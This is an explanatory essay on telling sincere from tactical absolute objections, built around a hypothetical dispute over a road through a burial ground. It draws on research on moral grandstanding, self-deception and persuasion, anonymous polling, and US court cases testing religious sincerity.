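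The people who would punish a retreat also have to notice it. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, connect audience costs to whether the public learns what its leaders have done. Schelling similarly argues that pledging one's reputation in bargaining has no force unless others can see both the original position and the final result. A vow made at a crowded meeting may not bind anyone if the final vote is by secret ballot. Secrecy can help a bluffer retreat unnoticed, but it can also relieve a representative of community pressure to be firmer than they feel.

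A pledge's wording may leave room to retreat. "No road will ever cross this ground" is harder to escape than "we will never accept disrespect to our ancestors", since the objector could later decide that a road with a memorial is respectful. Snyder and Borghard list ways governments back out of threats, such as saying that the other side's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a small response had carried out the threat. Someone else may also be able to release the objector. In the house example, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Similarly, an elder with the power to dissolve vows could release an objector who had made one.

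People may leave an exit in good faith, either to avoid promising more than they can deliver or to keep open a solution that protects the graves. When an opponent is ready to make a moderate concession, Schelling advises the bargainer to show that it is consistent with the opponent's earlier position. If the bargainer treats it as a surrender of the principle, he warns, the opponent may not make it. The group could, for example, describe a route around the known graves as a way of keeping the vow.

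Finally, the group should find out when the objector made the commitment. A vow made before the group announced that it would defer to vows can't have been an attempt to win that deference. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all objectors sincerely hold the burial ground sacred. Before the announcement, 20 percent of the sincere objectors and 2 percent of the others had sworn to protect it. Afterward, those shares rise to 90 percent and 60 percent. An objector who swore before the announcement has a 91 percent chance of being sincere, compared with about 55 percent for one who first swore after it. But an objector with no early vow still has a 45 percent chance of being sincere, because most people don't swear to protect something until someone threatens it.

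## Allowing for the wish to impress one's own side

An objector who swore to protect the burial ground before the group offered any deference may still have wanted the neighbours' respect. With the invented figures above, such a person had a 91 percent chance of being sincere, assuming that only 2 percent of insincere objectors had sworn so early. If the neighbours admire such vows and 10 percent of insincere objectors had sworn that early, the chance falls to 67 percent.

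Absolute claims can therefore appear even under a rule that gives them no weight. Suppose the five representatives decide by majority vote, and the road is certain to pass by four to one. Nothing the fifth says can change the result, so the rule itself offers no reward for exaggeration. But if the neighbours think better of someone who calls the ground sacred, the fifth gains by saying so and loses nothing. A better decision rule would not remove this reward for taking a public stand, which is distinct from an audience cost, the penalty for abandoning one.

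### Moral grandstanding

Tosi and Warmke's *Moral Grandstanding* (2016) gives the standard account of this behaviour. A grandstander makes a public moral statement largely because she wants other people to admire her moral qualities, or at least to think her decent. As a test, they suggest asking whether she would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of her afterwards. Her audience may be her own side, her opponents or anyone who will listen.

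A grandstander may be lying, like a politician who fakes sympathy for factory workers, or may believe every word and also want the applause. The fifth representative could be both a sincere absolutist and a grandstander, so signs of a wish to impress aren't evidence of a bluff. That wish does make the wording less informative, because the strength of the claim depends partly on who is in the room.

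The form of grandstanding most likely to produce absolute claims is what Tosi and Warmke call ramping up, in which each speaker tries to outdo the last. In their example, three people discuss a senator's misconduct. The first wants a public censure, the second says that anyone who cared about justice would seek the senator's removal, and the third proposes criminal charges. To explain this, they draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people want to hold the position their group admires but can't tell what it is until others have spoken. Someone who considers himself more devoted than most may have to take a harder line once he hears how devoted everyone else sounds.

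Suppose five neighbours each privately rate their opposition to the road at 5 out of 10, where 10 means "never, whatever the benefit". Each wants to sound one step firmer than anyone who has already spoken. The first says 5, the second says 6, and so on up to the fifth, who says 9. When the first speaks again, she has to say 10. Nobody can now sound firmer about the road itself, so the next person who wants to stand out has to find something else to call sacred, such as the footpath beside the graves. If the neighbours had written down their views before the meeting, they would all have written 5.

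Tosi and Warmke describe other forms of grandstanding that a group may meet at a hearing. Some speakers pile on, repeating what others have said so that they will be on the right side, and ten similar statements may therefore be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Others display excessive outrage, which is persuasive because people with stronger moral convictions do have stronger emotional reactions, as the psychologist Linda Skitka found. Still others declare that their view is self-evident and refuse to talk to anyone who can't see it. An objector who does this avoids every question about counterexamples, whether or not he has good answers.

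Identifying a particular grandstander is much harder. Warmke told the Prindle Institute that people do use public discussion to promote themselves, but that it can be very difficult to tell when.

### Measuring the motive

Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019), in *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, tried to measure the motive with a questionnaire. They wrote 29 statements, kept the ten that worked best, and asked people to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Some statements concern prestige, the wish to inspire others and gain their respect, and others concern dominance, the wish to shame or silence people who disagree. The six American samples ranged from 356 students to 2,519 adults matched to the national population.

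| | Prestige | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the six samples | 4.0 to 4.9 | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| Correlation with reported moral and political conflict | 0.21 to 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in one score account for about 9 percent of the differences in the other, so most of these links are modest. The links remained when the researchers allowed for personality traits such as narcissism. In one sample, 296 people answered again a month later. Those who had scored higher on dominance reported more conflict, even allowing for how much they had reported at the start. Those who had scored higher on prestige were more likely to say they had grown closer to a friend over moral or political beliefs, which is weak evidence that taking a moral stand may bring rewards from one's own side.

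Grubbs and colleagues found no consistent difference between left and right, but people at both ends of the political spectrum scored higher on prestige. *Moral Grandstanding and Political Polarization* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2020) reports the same link between prestige and extreme views. Its two adult samples match two from the earlier paper in size, average age and share of women, so it is not an independent replication.

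Better support comes from a European survey described in *Young men use moral outrage to claim status in political debates* (Petrova, 2026). The political scientist Sebastian Jungkunz gave the questionnaire to 8,420 adults in Germany, France, Greece and Hungary. Political extremity again mattered more than party. Men aged 18 to 35 had the highest dominance scores. A typical 18-year-old man scored one point higher than a woman of the same age, but the gap almost disappeared among the oldest people. Prestige scores varied little with age or sex. These are averages from online panels, and a group that discounted a young man's objection because of them would be treating him unfairly on very weak evidence.

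All this work relies on people's accounts of their own motives, which they may not know or want to admit. Some of the prestige statements also fit people who have no interest in status. Any sincere campaigner would agree with the one about hoping that others will come to share one's beliefs, and may score high and hold extreme views simply because they care a great deal. A group can't use the questionnaire to screen objectors, because it doesn't measure whether high scorers make more absolute claims or mean them less, and anyone who knew its purpose could answer modestly.

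### Why refusing to bend wins trust

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested one reason why an absolute stand might impress people. They told participants how someone else had answered a moral dilemma, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five others. Philosophers call refusing deontological, because it rests on a rule against harming people, and call pushing him utilitarian. The participants, who numbered over 2,400 according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2016), also played a game in which they could lend money to people who had given either answer. They generally trusted those who refused to push.

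In a conversation with Crockett published as Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests that this is because someone who judges by consequences might, in some circumstances, decide to break a rule when dealing with you. The fifth representative's neighbours could likewise reason that a person who would trade away the graves might trade away their interests too.

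Bostyn and Roets successfully replicated the basic finding in 2017, according to FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, but it doesn't hold for every dilemma. Even in the original experiments, people put more trust in someone who would kill a wounded soldier at the soldier's own request than in someone who would leave the soldier to be tortured. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reports a pilot study of 272 people that found the usual result for the footbridge dilemma and the opposite for a dilemma about flooding a small town to save a larger one.

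Their main experiment tested whether trust depended on the details of the dilemma or on the person doing the trusting. Each participant played nine rounds of a trust game. In every round they had 10 credits and could give any number to a partner. The researchers tripled the gift, and the partner could return any amount. In the first round, participants knew nothing about the partner. In the other eight, they saw how the partner had supposedly answered a dilemma, and then gave their own answer. The researchers varied five details, including how many people the sacrifice would save and whether the harm was fatal.

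Some of these details affected trust, but the participant's own view mattered much more. Both people who rejected the sacrifice and people who accepted it favoured partners who agreed with them. Bostyn and colleagues excluded 470 of their 1,400 participants, mostly because of a comprehension question that may have been confusing, but reached the same conclusions when they included everyone. So an absolute claim about the burial ground probably wins trust from neighbours who already oppose the road, and may win little or none from its supporters. We would expect this if many such claims are meant for the speaker's own side.

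The trust may also be undeserved. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* found that people who rejected a sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than those who accepted it, but behaved no more trustworthily when a partner had trusted them with money.

Staying quiet may also be risky. *The impact of moral judgment on bystanders' interpersonal trust* reports that people trusted someone who condemned a moral violation more than someone who was neutral or approved of it, with no significant difference between the neutral and approving cases. If the neighbours regard the road as a violation, they may trust a resident who says nothing no more than one who openly wants it, which gives the quiet resident a good reason to condemn the road too.

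The reasons a speaker gives also matter. Tamar Kreps and Benoît Monin reported five experiments in 2014, some using lines from real State of the Union speeches. Listeners thought that speakers who argued from consequences saw the issue less as a moral matter than speakers who argued from principle, and sometimes less than speakers who gave no reason. This affected how committed and authentic the speakers seemed. An objector who explains that the road would damage the soil and divide the village may therefore seem less serious than one who says only that it would be wrong.

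Politicians appear to benefit from the same impression. Marietta (2009), in *The Absolutist Advantage*, analysed the language of American presidential debates from 1976 to 2004. Republicans relied more on sacred rhetoric, which appeals to beliefs that are beyond dispute instead of reasoning about consequences, and this often gave them an advantage. Debates can't isolate the effect of the language as an experiment can, because the candidates also differ in many other ways. But absolute talk in a debate is clearly not an attempt to bargain, since the candidate wants votes from the public and no concession from the opponent.

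### The defence of moral signalling

Tosi and Warmke think grandstanding is usually wrong. It makes people cynical about moral talk, leaves them with less outrage for real injustices, and takes advantage of those who speak in good faith. They accept that it sometimes does good by drawing attention to a neglected cause or giving a divided group something to unite around.

Other philosophers are more favourable to what they call virtue signalling. Neil Levy argued in 2020 that public moral statements provide evidence, because they show how many people hold a view and how confident they are. If 50 residents speak up for the burial ground, their number is evidence even if all 50 wanted their neighbours to notice. Levy's argument is weakest when many people join in, since the later speakers may only be copying the earlier ones. Evan Westra argued in 2021 that signalling can help moral progress,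 because people are more willing to adopt a new norm when they see others adopting it. Simpson, Harrell and Willer (2013), in *Hidden Paths from Morality to Cooperation*, add that moral judgments promote trustworthiness as well as trust, which is more encouraging than the result from the trapdoor dilemma.

Jillian Jordan and David Rand showed in 2020 that concern for reputation can affect people even when they have no audience. In anonymous experiments with several thousand people, participants reported more outrage at a stranger's selfishness when they had no chance to show their own generosity by sharing money. Jordan and Rand explain that people react as if someone were watching out of habit, because their reputations are usually at stake in daily life. On this account, a person can feel real outrage partly because outrage usually looks good, and an interviewer would not find a calmer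 opinion beneath it.

A group gains little by accusing objectors of showing off. *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* recommends responding to the content of moral claims instead of guessing at the motives behind them. The group can also change who hears the claims, which reduces everyone's reward for impressing their own side without accusing anyone.

### Asking in private first

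The simplest change is to collect written answers before anyone speaks, because people who have already said "never" in public may repeat it in private to be consistent. Each resident could write how strongly they object and which changes to the plan would help, and the chair could then read out the results without names. In the earlier example, this would have produced five answers of 5 without a contest.

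Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are good evidence that privacy affects what people say. When everyone else gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, people went along with it about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. But his participants were following strangers on a question of fact, and neighbours may have more influence over one another's convictions. The students who overstated their disappointment in van Dijk and colleagues' bargaining experiment were also adjusting what they said for an audience, but that audience was the other side.

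A private answer removes the neighbours' reward but leaves any reward in the rule. By asking the same question in several settings, the group can separate the two. Suppose it divides a large community at random into three sets of 100 people, and gets these invented results:

| Setting | Who could reward an absolute claim | People who say "never" |
|---|---|---|
| A public meeting | The neighbours and the decision-makers | 80 |
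| A confidential letter to the decision-makers | The decision-makers | 50 |
| An anonymous survey that will not affect the decision | Nobody | 40 |

The neighbours' presence seems to account for about 30 of the 80 public claims, and the hope of influencing the decision for about 10 more. This reasoning fails if people don't believe the promises of confidentiality. The remaining 40 claims may not all be sincere either, since Jordan and Rand's participants reacted to reputation even when anonymous. Private claims can also outnumber public ones, because in a village that wants the road, someone who holds the burial ground sacred may say so only in private.

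When residents answer privately, they can't reply to reasons they haven't heard, and a shy objector may need to hear a bolder one before objecting. The group can reduce these drawbacks by holding an open discussion afterwards and letting people revise their answers. The revisions also show how much the discussion changed their answers.

### Anonymous and indirect questions

If residents don't trust a promise of anonymity, the group can use a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the researcher. Half the residents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "No benefit could justify a road through the burial ground." If the averages are 1.2 and 1.7, about half the residents agree with the extra statement.

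This protection makes the result imprecise. With 100 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the estimate of 50 percent could easily be wrong by 25 points in either direction. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 5,000 people. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor combined the available list experiments in 2020 and found that answers to direct questions on sensitive subjects were usually off by less than 10 points. A village survey would therefore often be too small to detect such a bias, and an ordinary anonymous questionnaire would usually do as well.

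Neither method can show whether a particular person is sincere. With five representatives, anonymity may not be possible, because everyone will guess who wrote the one objection. Anonymous answers also prevent the group from asking a follow-up question or offering the family that needs it help with moving a grave.

### Closing the room

A closed session lets representatives explore a compromise before their supporters hear about it. *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression* (Tosi and Warmke, 2021) argues that when people grandstand in a public forum, others are less likely to challenge popular views and less free to consider unorthodox ones. The convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret, and James Madison later said that it would never have agreed on a constitution if its debates had been public, though this is one participant's opinion and there is no comparison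 case to test it against.

The American central bank offers a better test. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that their meetings had been recorded and that the public would eventually read the transcripts. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) compared the discussions before and after, and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement. This suggests that publicity makes people conform, and among neighbours who all oppose a road, conforming would mean taking the hard line. But the committee members were experts talking about interest rates, so the study doesn't show that publicity produces absolute claims.

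Private talks work only if the participants expect them to stay private. An objector who thinks that someone will leak the discussion still has to impress the neighbours, and may be even more careful than in public, where he could explain himself. Secrecy also makes it easier to hide a corrupt bargain. If the fifth representative drops the objection and a relative then gets the contract to build the new cemetery, the community has a right to know what happened in between. The group could keep only the exploratory talks private, then publish the proposal, the reasons and each representative's vote, and allow time for objections before the decision becomes final.

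Some objectors will refuse a private session. They may believe they owe it to the dead to speak for them in public, and a group that treated the refusal as a sign of grandstanding would penalise them for that conviction.

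## Deciding what counts as sincere

Asking people in private removes some of their reasons to exaggerate, but the group still has to decide what it means by a sincere claim. Suppose a resident named Lena first opposed the road because it would lower the value of her house. She called the burial ground sacred to get her way, then spent a year defending it at meetings, and now she loses sleep over the graves. She is no longer lying, but she would never have come to believe the claim if making it had given her no advantage.

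A group could apply three tests of sincerity to someone who claims a sacred value. The belief test is whether she believes the claim now, which is roughly what courts ask of religious claimants. The origin test is whether she came to believe it for some reason other than the reward for saying it. The persistence test is whether she would still believe it if the reward vanished.

### Four objectors

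Lena has three neighbours who also call the ground sacred. Miriam has tended the graves since childhood. Victor dislikes traffic noise and knows he is bluffing. Owen began as a bluffer too and still doesn't think the ground is sacred, but he swore before the whole community never to accept the road and would now lose his position if he backed down.

| | Believes it now | Belief arose without the reward | Would keep the belief without the reward |
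|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam, the lifelong believer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Victor, the knowing bluffer | No | Has no such belief | Has no such belief |
| Lena, who came to believe | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Owen, bound by his pledge | No | Has no such belief | Has no such belief, but would still refuse |

The tests give consistent results for Miriam and for Victor. Lena passes the belief test but fails the origin test. Owen fails the belief test, yet he would keep refusing, as Miriam would, if the group stopped rewarding absolute claims.

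Applied strictly, the origin test would disqualify almost everyone. Miriam's parents presumably praised her for looking after the graves, so her belief was also rewarded as it formed. The test is more useful if it covers only the rewards that this decision offers, such as the power to stop the road. A recent belief is not necessarily strategic, since someone may have learned only last month that her grandmother lies in the burial ground.

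The persistence test matters because the road would be permanent. If Lena's distress would fade within a year of the dispute ending, overriding her does less harm than overriding Miriam. But the test depends on how Lena will feel in the future, and she may not know that herself.

### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 why there might be many people like Lena. If animals gain by deceiving one another, natural selection should favour those who are good at spotting deceit. It should then also favour deceivers who don't know they are deceiving anyone, since they have no knowledge of the deceit to give away. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed this into a general theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that people who deceive themselves avoid the signs and mental effort of conscious lying, and may be punished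 less if caught. On this account, Lena is a more effective objector than Victor, and questions designed to catch liars will not expose her.

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts the theory where there is an audience to fool, but thinks psychologists apply it too freely. In his view, a person deceives herself only if she holds two versions of the facts, and the part of her mind with the accurate version controls what the other part learns. Someone with only an inaccurate version is simply wrong, like a badly set thermostat. Pinker also rejects the idea that people deceive themselves to motivate themselves. A person who ought to take a risk with a 35 percent chance of success doesn't need to believe the chance is 70 percent. She could see the odds correctly and be a little more willing to take risks, without carrying a false belief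 into her other decisions.

Whether Lena still has an accurate record of her motives somewhere matters for the persistence test. If she does, it might resurface once the dispute is over, but if her new belief has replaced the old one, she has no earlier belief to return to.

*Protesting too much*, by McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, suggests instead that people deceive themselves mainly to escape the knowledge that they are behaving badly, and that any success in fooling others is a by-product. It compares self-deception to signalling between two people, with one part of the mind sending the message and another part judging it. If the judging part is not convinced, the person may keep repeating the message because stopping would amount to an admission. An objector who declares at every meeting that the ground is sacred may therefore be trying, without success, to persuade herself, in which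 case she does not clearly pass or fail the belief test.

Von Hippel and Trivers replied to these and other critics in *Reflections on self-deception* (2011) and concluded that their theory needed no major changes. McKay and colleagues pointed out that there was little direct evidence either way at the time.

### Coming to believe one's own case

Much of the better evidence comes from Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (*Self-Persuasion*, 2021). Two of them had earlier run a laboratory experiment in Munich, in which 288 people took an intelligence test and were ranked in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, in short face-to-face meetings, that they had come in the top two of their group. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and accurate estimates made them more likely to win a prize.

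Two people in every four are in the top two, so the average estimate should have been 50 percent. It was 57.8 percent among those who knew of no one to persuade and 62 percent among those who expected to persuade someone. That difference was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant without one participant who estimated 5 percent. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, with averages of 54.4 and 60.8 percent.

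The extra confidence helped the persuaders convince their listeners. Before the meetings, the researchers gave each persuader a hint about the result that was right three times in four, so luck made some people more confident and others less. Each percentage point of confidence gained this way raised the listeners' estimates by about 0.3 points, even though the persuaders spoke only one sentence. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people became more confident when they expected to persuade others, and more persuasive as a result. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways likely to produce good news.

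These experiments were about people's opinions of their own ability. Debating competitions are closer to a dispute over a road, because debaters argue about public questions and the organisers assign their sides at random. Schwardmann and his colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare for each hour-long debate. Before and after each one, they judged whether certain factual statements were true and whether their side of the question would win in most of the other rooms, again with prizes for accuracy. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic.

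| Difference between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that helped the proposal | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the case for the proposal | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps, not significant | 0.2 steps |

The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online competitions. The confidence gap there was already 6.9 points before the debate, so it grew less than the table suggests. An hour of hearing the other side did not clearly reduce any of the differences. At the online competitions, the difference in factual beliefs was still about 80 percent as large the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Experienced debaters distorted the facts about half as much as the others, but were just as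 overconfident about their side's case.

Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to preparation, because debaters spent more effort finding arguments for their own side and didn't allow for this imbalance. Lena could have changed in the same way. After a year of collecting reasons to protect the burial ground, she would know many more reasons to protect it than to build the road.

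Donations, the study's closest measure of values, changed least. The debaters came to believe convenient facts much more than they came to care about a cause. This suggests that a bluffer is more likely to overestimate the number of graves than to acquire a new sacred value. But the finding may not apply to Lena, because she argued for a year among neighbours who agreed with her, whereas a debater argues for an hour and then moves on to another topic.

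A group can try to record people's views before those people have a position to argue for. In bargaining experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues review, people read the evidence from a trial and negotiated a settlement. The two sides disagreed less about what was fair when they learned their side only after reading the evidence. A later replication found an effect about half as large. In the road example, the group could survey residents about the graves before it announces what people will get for making an absolute claim.

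### When a real feeling works as a commitment

Lena's feelings may help her even if nobody cares about her reasons, because they change what she will do. The economist Robert Frank explained how in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), using the example of a thief who considers stealing a briefcase worth $200. To get it back, the owner would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. An owner who cares only about money would let the matter drop, and a thief who knows this will take the briefcase. But if the owner really would be furious enough to go to court despite the lost earnings, and the thief knows it, the thief will leave the briefcase alone and the owner will never have to act on his anger.

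The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a similar argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Anger makes a threat believable because an angry person will carry it out even when it is no longer worthwhile, and gratitude does the same for a promise to return a favour. This works only if other people can detect the emotion. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, compares such passions to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would retaliate automatically against any attack but deterred nobody because its owners kept it secret. The emotion must also be hard to fake, or everyone would display it. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, review psychologists' early experiments on the theory, including work on smiles and scowls.

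Announcing an objection may strengthen the feeling behind it. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes that threats work partly through people's beliefs and emotions, and can have large effects where standard theory predicts none. If the group builds the road, an objector who said "never" in public and expected the group to listen may be angrier than one who kept quiet.

Shame and anger at giving in can make an ordinary objector fight in court instead of conceding, as Owen's pledge made him do. An assembly could release Owen from that pledge, but nobody has such power over Lena's feelings.

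Frank's argument also complicates the origin test. If he is right, people feel outrage partly because it protected their ancestors, so in one sense the feeling exists because it was useful. But the person who feels it did not choose it for that reason, and a group that disqualified every useful emotion would have to disqualify all emotions.

### Refusing even to look at the offer

*Identity, Dignity and Taboos* (Tirole and Bénabou, 2007) presents an economic model in which people are unsure of their own deepest values and infer them from what they have done. They like to believe that certain things are priceless to them, and to keep that belief, they may refuse even to consider a trade.

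In an example with invented numbers, half the residents are devoted to the burial ground and half are lukewarm. They know how they feel today, but later they will remember only what they did. A resident who is later certain that she was devoted gets a benefit of 8. The benefit shrinks in proportion to her certainty, so she gets 4 if she thinks there is an even chance that she was devoted.

The county now offers to tell any resident who asks what it would pay for the residents' consent. Hearing the terms is worth 3 on average to lukewarm residents, who might accept, and 1 to devoted residents, who almost certainly would not. If nobody asks, not asking reveals nothing about how devoted a resident is, and everyone keeps a self-image worth 4. Anyone who did ask would later conclude that she must have been lukewarm, and her self-image would be worth nothing. Since 4 is more than either 3 or 1,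 nobody asks, including some lukewarm residents who would have liked the offer.

Now suppose the county offers more generous terms, and hearing them is worth 6 to lukewarm residents. If all of them refused, the self-image they kept would be worth only 4, so some would do better to ask. If all of them asked, only devoted residents would refuse, so refusing would prove devotion and be worth 8, and some would do better to refuse. The result is that one in three lukewarm residents refuses. Three-quarters of those who refuse are then devoted, which makes refusing worth 6, the same as asking. All the lukewarm residents ask only when hearing the terms is worth more than 8.

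A refusal to discuss terms is therefore poor evidence of devotion when the offer is small, even if nobody is trying to fool the group, but better evidence when the offer is known to be generous. The chair could also send the terms to every household, so that nobody reveals anything by asking. Tirole and Bénabou add that pride can prevent a deal even when both sides know exactly what it is worth to each other, because people turn down "insultingly low" offers to protect their self-respect. An objector who angrily rejects a small payment may therefore be protecting her self-respect more than the graves.

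### Iran's nuclear programme

Political leaders who call a cause sacred for their own purposes might create sincere believers in large numbers. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues studied a possible example in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010). Iran's leaders had described the country's nuclear programme as an inalienable right and linked it to older struggles against foreign interference. The researchers surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, asking 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Fourteen percent said that Iran should not give up nuclear energy however great the benefits, and 13 percent said the same about weapons.

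Everyone then judged a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. Some people read only that deal, while others read a version that added either $40 billion for Iran or a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. People who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the deal less and expected more public anger when it came with either addition. Neither addition had this effect on other people, including those who held nuclear weapons sacred.

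This reaction, like the similar one among Palestinians and Israeli settlers in Atran and Axelrod's surveys, is evidence of real conviction, but the dispute was then only a few years old. Those who held the programme sacred were more religious than other respondents and felt closer to the government. They made up 15 percent of the respondents living in Iran and 10 percent of those abroad. These differences fit the idea that official rhetoric persuaded them. But devout supporters of the government might have felt strongly about national independence anyway, and a single survey can't show whether the conviction or the rhetoric came first.

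The evidence that the effect differed between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons is weak. A direct test of the difference fell short of significance for anger and showed no difference for approval. A clear difference would have been a useful clue to sincerity, because the government had promoted only energy and many religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. The respondents were also mostly young, male and educated, so the percentages don't describe the whole population.

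Iran's later conduct does not settle whether its leaders believed what they said. In 2015 they accepted strict limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief, and about three-quarters of Iranians in a University of Maryland poll approved. A government that was only bargaining would do this, but a sincere one could have too, because the deal let Iran keep enriching at a low level and so protected the right its leaders had called inalienable. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and in September the United Nations restored its earlier sanctions. Iran's refusal to give up enrichment under that pressure could have come from conviction or from the strategic value of being able to build a bomb.

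Unlike Lena, a citizen whom the leaders persuaded did not make his claim to gain an advantage, so he passes the origin test even if the politician who convinced him would fail every test.

### The price of professing a principle

The political theorist Jon Elster pointed out that a principle constrains the person who professes it, whether or not he means it. Someone who adopts a principle because it suits him will look like an opportunist if he drops it once it no longer does. People also grow suspicious when a principle fits the speaker's interests too perfectly, so a clever hypocrite picks one that goes slightly against them. Elster called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy, because people who only pretend to have principles may still behave better.

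Suppose Victor says that nobody should ever build on a grave. This saves him a loss of 4 from the road. But he also owns a field with a few old graves in it, and he has an even chance of soon being able to sell it to a builder for a gain of 10. If his neighbours would hold him to his word, the claim costs him 5 on average, so he does better to admit that he dislikes the noise. Miriam loses nothing by making the same claim, because she would never sell graves to a builder.

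The group can strengthen this effect by asking objectors to state the general principle behind their claim and recording it. This works less well on people who will never face the principle again. Victor could also say that only these graves are sacred. The group can't treat that as a trick, since Miriam might say it too.

### Can anyone tell the two kinds apart?

People can sometimes tell sincere absolutism from tactical absolutism. Victor and Miriam differ in what they did before the road was proposed, what they would give up for the graves, and how they treat other people's graves. None of these clues is conclusive, but together they can help a group judge sincerity much better than chance.

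The conclusion is nearly right about Lena and Miriam. When the decision is made, both believe what they say, and both would probably pass any test of honesty. Only their histories differ, and Lena may now misremember hers. The experiments can't show whether a particular person has persuaded herself, because they detect self-persuasion by comparing group averages. In the debating study, the two sides' factual beliefs differed on average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Someone who guessed a debater's side from one answer would be right only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

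### When the motive matters

For a single decision that nobody will imitate, the group mostly needs to know how much the objector would lose if overridden. Lena's distress counts as much as Miriam's if it is as deep and would last as long. Owen's loss counts too, although he never believed his claim. His vow has raised it from 4 to 6, because he will now fight in court. The supporters would gain 7, so the road is now worth at most 1 to the whole group, down from 3 before he swore. The group may resent this, but building the road out of resentment would not recover the lost 2.

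Motive matters more when other people will learn from the decision. Suppose dropping the road for Lena avoids a net harm of 27, the figure used earlier for overriding a conviction. If ten ordinary objectors to similar roads then hear of this and talk themselves into the same belief, and the group gives way each time, it gives up a benefit of 3 on each road, or 30 in total, which is more than the 27 it saved. A group that sets a lasting rule therefore has reason to give less weight to convictions that the rule produced, provided it can identify them without turning away people like the woman who has just found her grandmother's grave.

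The group also needs to know a person's motive before blaming them. Victor lied, but Lena's present claim is honest, and punishing her for it would teach others to hide changes in their views.

Motive also affects which solutions will work. Miriam needs the graves left alone. Owen needs his supporters to release him from his vow, and might then welcome the road. Victor may settle for a noise barrier, if he can ask for one without admitting he lied. Lena might have accepted compensation for her house a year ago, but offering it now could insult her.

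## Testing sincerity in courts and official hearings

Courts that hear religious claims mostly apply the belief test, so Lena would probably succeed if she convinced a judge that she now believes what she says. American judges have spent about eighty years working out how to test sincerity without also ruling on whether the belief is true.

### Truth and sincerity

The leading case concerned the "I Am" movement, which Guy Ballard and his family promoted by mail. The Ballards said they were divine messengers and could heal incurable diseases. Prosecutors charged them with fraud, alleging that the family knew 18 of its claims were false. The trial judge told the jurors to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed in the events they described, such as a handshake with Jesus, and not whether those events had happened. The jury convicted them, but an appeals court ordered a new trial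 because it thought the jury should also have considered whether the claims were true.

In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court held that no jury may decide whether a religious doctrine is true. If juries could decide this, a hostile one could send people to jail for teaching the miracles of the New Testament. The majority left open whether a jury may judge sincerity and sent the case back to the appeals court. Two years later, the Supreme Court threw out the indictment on unrelated grounds, because officials had kept women off the jury.

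Two dissenting justices in *United States v. Ballard* disagreed about whether a court can judge whether someone sincerely holds a belief without judging whether the belief is true. Chief Justice Stone would have upheld the convictions because a person's state of mind is a fact, and people can lie about it just as they can lie about their health. Justice Jackson thought the Ballards' teachings were "humbug" but wanted to dismiss the case. He argued that the best evidence that someone lied about an event is that it never happened, and the court could not consider that evidence. He also expected judges who did not share a belief to doubt that anyone else could hold it.

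As a hypothetical example, suppose a hearing officer initially thinks that half the people who profess a familiar belief are sincere, but only one in ten of those who profess a strange one. Two claimants, one with each kind of belief, then produce equally good evidence, of a kind three times as common among sincere people as among bluffers. The officer should put the chance of sincerity at 75 percent for the claimant with the familiar belief and 25 percent for the other. The first claimant wins and the second loses, although the officer never ruled on whether either belief was true.

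### What conscientious objectors had to show

The military draft forced officials to judge sincerity in many cases. American law exempted people who opposed "war in any form" because of their religious training and belief, which it defined as belief in a relation to a Supreme Being. Daniel Seeger told his draft board that he preferred to leave the question of God open, and that he had a religious faith in "a purely ethical creed". The board denied him an exemption solely because of these views.

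In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court decided in Seeger's favour. A belief qualified if it was sincere and held the same place in the claimant's life as belief in God does for a conventional believer. Officials could not reject a belief as untrue or incomprehensible, but in every case they had to decide whether the claimant truly held it.

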